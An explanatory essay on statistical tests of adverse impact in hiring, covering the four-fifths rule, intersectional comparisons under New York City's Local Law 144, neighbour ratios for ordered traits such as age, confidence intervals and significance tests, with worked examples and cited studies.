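| White women | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

The selection rate is 0.50 for white applicants and 0.40 for Black applicants, and it is also 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. Both ratios are 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule. But Black women are selected at 0.60 times the rate of white men, white women or Black men. Worse treatment can go unnoticed when the intersectional group is smaller. If only 25 Black women had applied and the employer had rejected all of them, the race and sex ratios would both still be 0.80.

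Conversely, Foulds and colleagues prove that a process that is ε-differentially fair for all combinations of traits is at least as fair for each trait alone. The same holds for the all-pairs ratio. The rate for all women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for white women, Black women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and highest intersectional rates. Merging groups therefore cannot move the lowest and highest rates further apart.

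The EEOC's questions and answers told employers to compare men with women, and race and ethnic groups with one another, but stated that there was "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups" that combine race and sex. The federal agencies thought that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could still suggest discrimination, which would cover the 25 rejected women.

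A selection process that passes the four-fifths rule for race and for sex separately may still fail it for Black women, even if they face no special disadvantage beyond those of race and sex. Suppose that being Black multiplies an applicant's chance of selection by 0.85, and so does being a woman. Each ratio passes on its own, but the ratio of Black women's selection rate to white men's is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, which fails. If the two effects are equal, each ratio must be at least about 0.89 for the combination to pass.

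The best argument for the agencies' position is that small groups have unreliable rates. Duong and Conrad warn that with many small groups, chance alone pushes some rates up and others down, so the worst-case gap tends to look larger than it is. They suggest measuring each trait separately when there are very many subgroups.

In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a different measure, which gives small groups less weight because their rates are uncertain. It multiplies the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In the invented table this gives 0.036 for A, 0.018 for C and 0.015 for D. A gets the worst score because it is the largest group, and D scores better than C despite having the lowest selection rate.

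Foulds and colleagues object that weighting by group size discounts the minorities that most need protection. In the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and gender, they found that only large groups got high unfairness scores under the weighted measure, whereas groups of various sizes had similarly high values of ε. They concede that their method gives a weaker guarantee than Kearns's that results from a sample will hold in the wider population. Weighting still seems the wrong remedy, because it mixes up how badly a group does with how sure one can be about it. An auditor can report D's ratio and its uncertainty separately.

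### Local Law 144

New York City requires the intersectional comparison that the federal agencies left out. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. Auditors must calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. They must also state how many people they left out because their category was unknown.

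DCWP illustrates this with an example of 2,571 applicants. The ratio for women is 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84. But among the 14 combinations of race and sex, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. This is because the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, compared with 215 of 412 white men. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

The rule lets the auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor could therefore leave out Native American women, and since the next lowest ratio is 0.806, every published ratio could be above 0.8. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish the category's numbers, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

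DCWP's example also contains a mistake. The table by race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the combined table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. The overall Hispanic rate is a weighted average of those two, so it can't be 50%. The counts in the combined table add up to the same totals as the table by sex, so the error is probably in the table by race. The correct Hispanic ratio would then be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

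Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. In a second example, with 168 applicants, the lowest ratio is 0.82 by sex, 0.58 by race and 0.33 for combinations of sex and race. The 0.33 compares Asian women, 3 of 12 of whom scored above the median, with Hispanic men, 12 of 16 of whom did.

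Using the median as the cut-off assumes that half of all applicants are selected. Employers often select far fewer, which tends to lower the ratio. For the earlier bell curves half a standard deviation apart, with groups of equal size, the ratio is 0.67 at the median and 0.27 at the highest cut-off.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised both this measure and an earlier draft that compared average scores. They constructed cases in which two groups have the same average and median but different spreads. For instance, if both groups' scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 and standard deviations of 8 and 12, both measures give a ratio of 1. With a cut-off of 62, though, 7% of the first group and 16% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.42.

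They then examined ten models that a recruitment company had used to score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median score with those at the pass mark, for gender and for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8 at one cut-off but no group did at the other. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the pass mark. Under one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark. In the fourth, the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80 at the median and 0.91 at the pass mark.

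Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, so it also did not reveal the gap. The share was 0.65, below their threshold of 0.8, so it did reveal the gap. They agree that when the employer's cut-off is known, the ratio at that cut-off should be used.

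An auditor may not know which cut-off an employer uses, because the rule allows several employers to pool their data for one audit, and each may set its own. This is probably the best argument for a fixed threshold such as the median. But the auditor can still report the ratio for the top tenth of scores next to the ratio at the median, with almost no extra work.

According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, Local Law 144 requires the audit but no specific action on its results, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Title VII still applies, and a rejected applicant could use the published figures to decide whether to sue.

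## What does comparing neighbouring groups show, and what does it miss?

New York City's impact ratio divides every group's selection rate by the highest. Another approach is to line the groups up in a row and compare only those that stand next to each other. For K groups with selection rates p(1), p(2), …, p(K), in that order, the neighbour ratio is the smallest value, over k = 1 to K − 1, of

min( p(k) / p(k+1), p(k+1) / p(k) ).

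This expression is the ordinary disparate impact ratio of two adjacent groups, since one of the two fractions always has the lower rate on top. Four groups in a row form six pairs, of which three are adjacent, so the neighbour ratio leaves out the other three.

The neighbour ratio is a constructed measure, not an established one. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) defines disparate impact for intersectional groups as the minimum over all pairs. The documentation of Calibrax, a software library, describes the same minimum of a fraction and its inverse, but also over all pairs. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists four ways to extend fairness measures to several groups. One merges all the less privileged groups and compares them with the privileged one, and another averages each group's gap from it.

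The measure closest to the neighbour ratio is the average gap between consecutive groups in an ordering, from Wang and Gupta (2020), *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*. The gaps keep their signs, so the middle groups' rates cancel. In the invented table, the gaps sum to (0.50 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.32) + (0.32 − 0.26) = 0.24, which is A's rate minus D's, whatever the rates of B and C. The neighbour ratio avoids this cancellation by taking the worst adjacent pair.

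### The same four groups in different orders

| Order | Ratios of adjacent pairs | Neighbour ratio | All-pairs ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| C, A, B, D | 0.64, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| A, D, B, C | 0.52, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The employer's decisions are the same in every row of the table, but the first order passes the four-fifths rule and the other two fail it. Four groups have 12 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. One of the 12 gives 0.80, one gives 0.65, four give 0.64 and six give 0.52.

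The neighbour ratio equals the all-pairs ratio only when the groups with the highest and lowest rates, here A and D, are next to each other. If K groups are listed in random order, the chance that this happens is 2/K, which is one in two for four groups and one in seven for the 14 combinations of race and sex in New York's rule.

### How far the two ratios can differ

Suppose that the neighbour ratio is r and that every group has a rate above zero. The all-pairs ratio can't be higher than r, because the adjacent pairs are among all the pairs. It also has a lower limit. We can get from any group to any other by walking along the row, and each step multiplies the rate by at least r. The walk takes at most K − 1 steps, so

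r^(K−1) ≤ all-pairs ratio ≤ r.

For the order A, B, C, D, the all-pairs ratio must lie between 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.80. The actual ratio is 0.52, close to the lower limit, because the rate falls by about a fifth at every step and these gaps multiply along the row, even though each is tolerable on its own.

| Groups in the row | Lowest all-pairs ratio possible with a neighbour ratio of 0.80 | Neighbour ratio that guarantees an all-pairs ratio of 0.80 |
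|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.895 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.929 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.976 |

Ratios between neighbouring groups multiply along the row, so guaranteeing the four-fifths rule across four groups requires a ratio of about 0.93 between each pair of neighbours. If the threshold for neighbours is only 0.8, the gap between the ends can grow much larger as groups are added. With ten groups, people at one end could have about an eighth of the chance of being selected that people at the other end have.

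Sorting the groups by selection rate always gives the most lenient result. In the invented table, group A must stand next to B, C or D in any order, and none of those has a rate above 0.40. So at least one adjacent pair has a ratio of 0.80 or less, and no order can do better than the sorted one. The same argument works for any number of groups. In the sorted row, the adjacent pair with the smallest ratio marks a gap between the groups above it and the groups below it. In any other order, a group from above must stand next to a group from below somewhere, and their ratio can't be higher than the one across the gap.

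The neighbour ratio is lowest when the order puts the groups with the highest and lowest rates side by side, and it then equals the all-pairs ratio. An analyst who sees the rates before choosing the order can pick the one that gives the highest ratio. An analyst can also end up with that order without bad intentions, since alphabetical order is the most lenient one in the invented table.

### Closing the row into a ring

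In a row of three or more groups, comparing only neighbours never compares the first group with the last. Adding that comparison turns the row into a ring. With three groups, the ring contains all three pairs, so the result always equals the all-pairs ratio. With four groups it contains four of the six pairs, and with ten groups it contains 10 of 45.

A ring in the order A, B, C, D includes the pair D and A, so its smallest ratio is 0.52. A ring in the order A, B, D, C has ratios of 0.80, 0.65, 0.81 and 0.64, so its smallest is 0.64. It misses the worst pair because A and D are on opposite sides. The ring still narrows the possible error, since two groups in a ring of four are never more than two steps apart. If the smallest neighbour ratio is r, the all-pairs ratio is at least r², so a smallest neighbour ratio of 0.895 guarantees an all-pairs ratio of at least 0.80.

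When rates only fall or only rise along the row, the two end groups have the highest and lowest rates. The ring adds a comparison of these two groups, so it is exact for any number of groups. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives the same result without the other comparisons.

### Dropping the inverse

Computing only p(k) / p(k+1), without the inverse, gives a measure that depends on the direction in which the groups are listed. For the order A, B, C, D the three fractions are 1.25, 1.25 and 1.23, so the minimum is 1.23, far above the threshold. For the order D, C, B, A the minimum is 0.80. When the rates are in descending order, the measure misses every gap, however wide. Rates of 90%, 9% and 1%, for example, would give fractions of 10 and 9.

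A one-sided comparison can also be deliberate. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, and under the federal rules that interpret it, employers may favour an older person over a younger one because of age, even if the younger person is at least 40 (Code of Federal Regulations (2019)). A check against this law needs only the older band's rate divided by the younger band's, so with p(k) / p(k+1), the age bands must be ordered from oldest to youngest. The federal rules allow state and local laws to prohibit preferring older people, and an employer covered by such a law needs the comparison in both directions.

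Wang and Gupta also used a one-sided measure. Their data came from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to fund classroom projects, and they divided schools into four poverty levels. They wanted to favour poorer schools, so they counted only gaps in which a less poor level had the higher rate. They trained one model without constraints and another that could never lower a project's score because its school was poorer or because it reached more students, all else being equal. When poverty level and number of students reached were the only inputs, the constraint cut the largest gap from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points. With all 28 inputs, it cut the gap from 0.75 to 0.26 points.

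Wang and Gupta took the largest gap over all ordered pairs of groups, not only neighbours. This seems better, because one-sided gaps between neighbours add up along a row of groups just as two-sided ones do. They also show that their constraint can't guarantee the right order of group rates, since poorer schools may differ in other inputs that lower their scores.

### Does it save computation?

The neighbour ratio is slower to compute than the all-pairs ratio, which needs only one pass over the rates and one division. For 14 groups, the neighbour ratio needs 13 divisions, which saves work only compared with a program that naively divides all 91 pairs. Both ratios take almost no time to compute compared with counting applicants and selections. The neighbour ratio has no advantage in training either, because it is also a minimum and causes the same trouble for gradient methods.

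The saving from comparing only neighbouring groups would be real if the comparison involved something more complicated than single rates. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) deals with models that predict a number, such as a salary, and compares groups rank by rank, for example one group's median with another's. If a limit ε applies at each rank separately, the pairwise limits reduce to one condition at each rank, that the highest group's value minus the lowest's is at most ε. If the limit applies to a gap combined over all ranks, the pairwise limits don't reduce this way, and all of them must be enforced together.

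With 14 groups, comparing neighbours would require 13 limits instead of 91, but the guarantee would be much weaker, since the groups at the two ends could differ by up to 13 times the limit.

### Traits with a natural order

The neighbour ratio makes most sense for traits that have a natural order, such as age or skin tone on a scale from light to dark. Race, religion and national origin have no such order. The example below uses five age bands at two invented employers to show what the neighbour ratio can add.

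| Age band | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 35–44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 45–54 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 55–64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 65 and over | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All-pairs ratio | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Neighbour ratio | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The all-pairs ratio is the same for both employers. The neighbour ratio distinguishes a gradual decline from a sudden drop and shows where the drop is. People aged 54 and 55 have had similar careers, so experience or training is unlikely to explain a sudden drop between their bands. The cause may be a rule, such as a limit on years since graduation. But applicants aged 65 and over are no better off with the first employer, and the neighbour ratio does not show how badly they do.

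A gradual trend sometimes has a legitimate explanation. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the average prediction for African-American men fell sharply with age. Older people do reoffend less, so a low ratio between the youngest and oldest bands doesn't by itself show that the model is faulty. A jump between adjacent bands would need more explanation. However, deciding whether a trend is legitimate takes evidence beyond the ratio. A decline in hiring rates with age, for example, may be what age-discrimination law is meant to prevent.

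### Where one band ends and the next begins

The neighbour ratio depends heavily on how an ordered trait is cut into bands, though this choice may be harmless for ranking methods. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) tests its method on intensive-care patients grouped by age, with five bands in one experiment and ten in another. Suppose the oldest band's selection rate is half the youngest band's, and the rate falls by the same percentage at each step. The neighbour ratio is 0.71 with three bands, 0.84 with five and 0.93 with ten. An employer could therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 by reporting finer bands.

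Chance differences between neighbouring groups, however, grow as the bands get narrower, because each band contains fewer people and its rate varies more. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* reports that many groups became very small once the data were divided finely by age and also by gender and ethnicity.

A band can also hide a sudden drop in the selection rate that falls inside it. Suppose A, B and C in the invented table are consecutive age bands, and the true selection rate falls from 0.50 to 0.32 at a single age inside band B. If four-ninths of B's applicants are younger than that, B's average is 0.40. Both neighbour ratios are then 0.80, as if the rate declined gradually, while the ratio at the actual drop is 0.64. Any drop with a ratio of at least 0.64 can be split this way into two steps that both pass.

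One remedy is to choose the boundaries from the data. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) does this for skin tone. Researchers usually sort people by eye into the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale or the ten of the Monk scale, but this paper estimates skin colour from photographs as a continuous quantity. Its algorithm, FairGroups, then searches for the cuts that divide this range into bands whose rates differ most from the overall rate, giving larger bands more weight.

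The first test of FairGroups used artificial data, a scale from 0 to 100 with five segments whose true rates were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. FairGroups found the boundaries almost exactly. Each rate is 20 percentage points above the one before, but the ratios between neighbours are 0.33, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.78, so the worst neighbour ratio is at the bottom of the scale. The all-pairs ratio, which compares the lowest rate with the highest, is 0.11.

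Shilova and colleagues next trained a model on photographs of women that annotators had labelled "attractive" or not. They used this label, which is known to be biased, only as an illustration. Both the labels and the model's predictions became less favourable as skin got darker, and for the darkest tones the gap was wider in the predictions than in the labels. They then adjusted the model's scores separately for each skin-tone band and measured how strongly the predictions still depended on skin tone, with 0 meaning not at all. This dependence fell from 0.126 to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick bands and to 0.039 with their own. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.2% and 78.1% respectively.

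Cuts chosen to maximise differences will show some difference even where no real one exists. Shilova and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running the same model on a second collection of photographs, where FairGroups chose similar cuts. An auditor who uses such bands for the neighbour ratio should choose the cuts on one set of applicants and compute the ratio on another.

### What the neighbour ratio needs beside it

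Age and skin tone rarely matter alone. If an employer selects half of all men and a quarter of all women in every age band, the ratio between neighbouring age bands is 1 within each sex, and only comparing men with women reveals the gap. Two ordered traits raise a similar problem because the groups form a grid instead of a row. Shilova and colleagues divided skin colour by both lightness and hue. With the customary cuts, one of the four groups appeared to have an average rate, but with cuts chosen by FairGroups, a group in the same region was about 20 points below average.

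American law doesn't compare neighbouring age bands either. The scope section of the Uniform Guidelines, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, excludes duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The four-fifths rule therefore never officially covered age, and anyone who applies 0.8 to age bands is using a threshold written for other characteristics. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court let workers aged 50 and over base a disparate impact claim on a comparison with all their younger colleagues. Some other appeals courts allow only comparisons between workers on either side of 40. Both approaches draw one line and compare everyone above it with everyone below.

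For an ordered trait, an auditor should publish the neighbour ratio with the all-pairs ratio, which takes no extra work, and list the rate in every band. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) shows why the rates matter. It describes a model that predicted which farm businesses would default on loans. After an adjustment meant to make the model fairer, the ratio between partnerships and corporations rose from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity. But the share of businesses predicted to default also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, when only 5% actually defaulted.

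## When is a ratio below 0.8 only chance?

Selection rates are not enough without some indication of how much chance affected them. The employer in the invented table selected 13 people from group D. Three more selections would have raised D's ratio against A from 0.52 to 0.64, and three fewer would have lowered it to 0.40.

The ratio of 0.52 is exact for these 250 applicants. But an agency or a court usually wants to know how the selection procedure treats the two groups in general, and the observed ratio is only an estimate of that. The true ratio is the one the same procedure would produce over a very large number of similar applicants. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that tests for chance have no purpose if an employer uses a procedure once and nobody wants to draw conclusions beyond those applicants.

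### The interval around a ratio

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true values, produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. Ratios can't fall below 0 but can rise without limit, so statisticians often calculate the interval for the ratio's natural logarithm and then convert it back.

The observed rate p of a group of n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the logarithm divides this by p², which leaves (1 − p)/(np). The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, and the two groups' errors are independent, so the variances add up:

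variance of ln(ratio) = (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂).

For D and A, the estimated variance of the log ratio is 0.74/13 + 0.50/100 = 0.062, so the standard error is 0.249. The logarithm of 0.52 is −0.654, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives −1.142 to −0.166, or a ratio between 0.32 and 0.85. This interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it includes 0.8, so the data do not rule out a true ratio that passes the four-fifths rule.

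For B against A, the ratio is 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. The data are compatible with both equal treatment and a ratio far below the threshold.

Since np is the number of people selected, each group's share of the variance equals 1/selected − 1/applicants. Nearly all the uncertainty about D's ratio comes from D having only 13 selections. Even with unlimited applicants from A, the interval would narrow only to 0.33–0.83.

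*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) derives an interval for the ratio itself. It proves that the error in the observed ratio approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, and gives a formula for the curve's width. The interval is the ratio plus or minus 1.96 × ratio × the standard error above. For D this gives 0.27 to 0.77, which excludes 0.8, so the two methods give different answers on whether D's true ratio could pass.

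The two methods also lead to different conclusions about B. The direct interval is 0.61 to 0.99, which just excludes 1, the ratio for equal rates. But if we divide A's rate by B's, the ratio is 1.25 and the direct interval is 0.95 to 1.55, which includes 1. The logarithmic method leads to the same conclusion whichever rate is on top. A review of the methods, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), recommends the direct interval except in samples of about 50 or fewer, where it behaves erratically. That exception covers D, which has 50 applicants. Because the direct method's conclusion can depend on which rate is on top, there is reason to prefer the logarithmic method for larger groups too.

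Besse and colleagues applied their interval to a dataset of German credit decisions. The ratio between applicants of foreign and native origin was 0.77, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They concluded that the data did not show discrimination, because the ratio was not significantly below 0.8. However, the formal test in the same paper starts from the opposite assumption, that the ratio is 0.8 or less, and the German figures would not be enough to reject that assumption either. When the interval includes 0.8, the side with the burden of proof loses. In an American lawsuit that is initially the worker, but a regulator that certifies models could put the burden on the developer.

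The intervals also help to judge whether a model has widened a gap. In census data on American incomes, women were 0.36 times as likely as men to earn over $50,000, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39. A simple model trained on the data predicted high incomes with a ratio of 0.25 (0.21 to 0.30), which is clearly worse. A more complex model had a ratio of 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37), but the evidence that it widened the gap is weaker because the intervals overlap. Two results can still differ significantly when their separate intervals overlap, as in the 2023 review's example of rates of 60% among 200 people and 48% among 257.

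### False alarms and misses

In *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Greenberg (1979) calculated how often the four-fifths rule gives the wrong answer for two and three groups over a range of true rates. The error can be a false alarm, where the observed ratio is below 0.8 although the true rates are equal, or a miss, where the true rates differ but the observed ratio is at least 0.8. Greenberg found that both error rates could be large in many situations.

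The table below shows approximately how often false alarms and misses occur with two groups of equal size. The false alarm figures assume that both groups have a true selection rate of 0.30. The miss figures assume true selection rates of 0.30 and 0.21, a ratio of 0.70. The last column shows how often a standard significance test misses this difference. That test gives false alarms about 5% of the time at any group size.

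| Applicants per group | False alarms, four-fifths rule | Misses, four-fifths rule | Misses, 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 69% |
| 200 | 14% | 22% | 46% |
| 500 | 2% | 11% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% |

With 100 applicants in each group, the four-fifths rule is wrong about three times in ten whether or not there is a real gap. The significance test avoids most of the false alarms but misses more than two-thirds of the real gaps. Collins and Morris (2008) compared several significance tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* and found them of limited value in small samples because they miss so many real gaps.

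*Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (Boardman, 1979) considers employers with a fixed number of jobs, so that each job given to one group is lost to the other. Suppose an employer has 60 jobs and 100 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups. The ratio falls below 0.8 if either group gets 26 jobs or fewer, since 26/34 is 0.76. If chance alone decides, this happens about 28% of the time, close to the 30% in the table.

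Later simulations made the hiring process more realistic. In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated employers who select in two stages from groups with identical abilities. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority, and selection rates of 10% or 30%, the rule gave a false alarm in 10% to 35% of cases. Testing each low ratio for statistical significance removed many of these false alarms. In a second set of simulations, the groups' test scores differed by amounts typical in practice. Employers who used a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview failed the rule about 75% of the time.

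### The rule against significance tests

Courts tend to ask whether a gap is larger than chance would easily produce. One common method is Fisher's exact test. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. Fisher's test takes the 20 applicants and five jobs as given and calculates how likely each split of the jobs would be by chance. A three-to-two split, in either direction, would occur 70% of the time. Every other split is more uneven, so a gap at least this large was certain, and the result is no evidence that the firm treats men and women differently.

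For larger samples, the two-standard-deviation test is easier to compute. It divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p is the selection rate of both groups together. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would come up by chance roughly one time in 20. In the invented table, z is 3.0 for D against A, 3.0 for C and 1.9 for B, so the gaps for C and D are significant and the gap for B narrowly isn't.

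Raghavan and Kim contrast their firm with one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio is again 0.67, and they rightly call this disparity more meaningful. But z is only 1.6, so even this disparity is not significant at the 5% level. At the same rates, it would become significant with about 145 applicants in each group.

*What Happened in Hazelwood* (Meier, Sacks and Zabell, 1984) collects counts from real lawsuits in which the ratio and the significance test lead to different conclusions. Three of these cases appear below, along with Raghavan and Kim's smaller firm.

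| Case | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* | 248 of 277 | 453 of 469 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| *Jackson v. Nassau County* | 40 of 55 | 99 of 113 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.99 | Yes |
| *Cormier v. PPG Industries* | 24 of 1,050 | 86 of 2,499 | 0.66 | 0.42–1.04 | No |
| Firm with 20 applicants | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.14–3.17 | No |

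In *Moore*, Black clerks passed a promotion test at 0.93 times the rate of white clerks. The gap was almost four standard errors wide, but the trial court did not consider it substantial, and the appeals court agreed. The interval for the ratio lies entirely between 0.8 and 1, which makes that decision easy to understand. A large number of applicants does not guarantee a precise ratio. In *Cormier*, the company had 3,549 applicants but hired only 24 Black applicants and 86 white ones.

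The legal scholar Elaine Shoben proposed in 1978 to replace the four-fifths rule with a significance test, because the rule ignores sample size. Meier and colleagues disagreed because, with enough applicants, a significance test will detect any difference, however small, and two groups' pass rates are almost never identical. They read the Uniform Guidelines as requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference, and considered this a better standard than significance alone.

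They also doubted that job applicants fit the assumptions behind the tests, which treat each person's result as independent of everyone else's. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group pass and 60 of 100 in the other, so that z is 2.8. If the applicants come in clusters of four who pass or fail together, perhaps because they trained together, there are really only 25 independent results per group, with 10 passes in one and 15 in the other, and z falls to 1.4. The confidence intervals above rely on the same assumption, so they are probably too narrow for many real applicant pools.

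Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap reduces false alarms, but it misses more real gaps than either test alone. That trade-off suits a court deciding whether an employer should bear the expense of a defence, but it is much less suitable for an employer's own monitoring, because investigating an early warning costs little.

### What more groups add

As Duong and Conrad warned, chance alone tends to widen the gap between the lowest and highest rates, which makes the observed all-pairs ratio too low. The effect grows with the number of groups.

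Suppose every group has 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 0.3. Each group's observed rate has a standard error of 0.046. With two groups, the expected lowest rate is 0.274 and the expected highest is 0.326, which gives a ratio of 0.84. With five groups, the expected rates are 0.247 and 0.353, and the ratio is 0.70. Even though the employer treats all five groups identically, the lowest observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the highest more than 80% of the time.

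Greenberg considered up to ten groups with equal true selection rates and calculated how many applicants each group needs before the expected lowest observed rate is at least four-fifths of the expected highest. The last column below gives this number for a true rate of 0.3.

| Number of groups | Expected lowest rate / expected highest, 100 applicants each | Applicants per group needed for 0.80 |
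|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | about 60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | about 135 |
| 5 | 0.70 | about 255 |
| 10 | 0.62 | about 450 |
| 14 | 0.59 | about 550 |

The last row covers the 14 combinations of sex and race in New York's rule. If each combination had 100 applicants, a tool equally likely to select applicants from every combination would typically show a ratio of about 0.59. Ratios computed on the small batches of data used in training are also biased downward.

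One way to avoid it is to test all the groups together with a chi-squared test, which compares the number selected in each group with the number expected if every group had the overall rate. For the four groups in the invented table, chance alone would produce differences at least this large only about once in 500 times. But the test does not show which group is worse off, so someone still has to compare the groups one by one.

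### Corrections for many comparisons

Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons against A, a gap must be significant at the 1.7% level instead of 5%, and the gaps for C and D still are. With hundreds of comparisons, the correction becomes so strict that it misses most real gaps.

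The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the m results by p-value, smallest first, and compares the p-value in place i with 5% × i/m. It then flags the last result whose p-value is at or below its limit, along with every result ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on 4.2 million job applications in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The company pymetrics had screened the applicants with online games and recommended some of them to employers. Across all applications, the lowest ratio among the four main racial groups was 0.90. They then tested each of the 1,746 positions separately and counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant.

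| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The overall ratio of 0.90 is precise, but it doesn't show the positions where Black and Asian applicants did much worse. Splitting the data by position identifies them, but the samples are smaller and there are hundreds of tests. For Hispanic applicants, correcting for the number of tests reduces the flagged positions from 46 to about six. Some of the roughly 40 positions removed probably have real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose which employers to investigate.

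The size of the correction also depends on whose audit it is. An employer with one position runs one test per group, while a vendor with hundreds of clients runs hundreds, so the same gap can be significant in the employer's audit but not in the vendor's, although an applicant turned down for that position has the same complaint either way. The 2023 review suggests tolerating a larger share of false alarms, between 10% and 25%, if missing a discriminatory policy would do serious harm.

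### Groups too small to test

Auditors often leave out small groups to avoid unreliable ratios. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the positions for Black applicants. About 60% of all applicants had not reported a race. The researchers expect their figures to understate the true adverse impact.

A fixed minimum group size works poorly because the number of people needed depends on the selection rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which any result could count as significant. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, because with fewer, all of them could too easily be rejected by chance. If the employer rejects half, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough. A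 minimum of 30 is therefore too low for the first employer and higher than necessary for the second. It would also have excluded the 25 Black women in the earlier example, all of whom the employer rejected while selecting half of everyone else. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in 30 million.

Ferrara and colleagues keep small groups in the audit but change the method. If any of the four counts (selected and rejected in each group) is below 30, they use a Bayesian calculation. They first assume that all selection rates are equally likely, then update this with the observed counts and draw many random pairs of rates from the result. The middle 95% of the ratios from these pairs form the interval, which for D against A runs from about 0.31 to 0.81.

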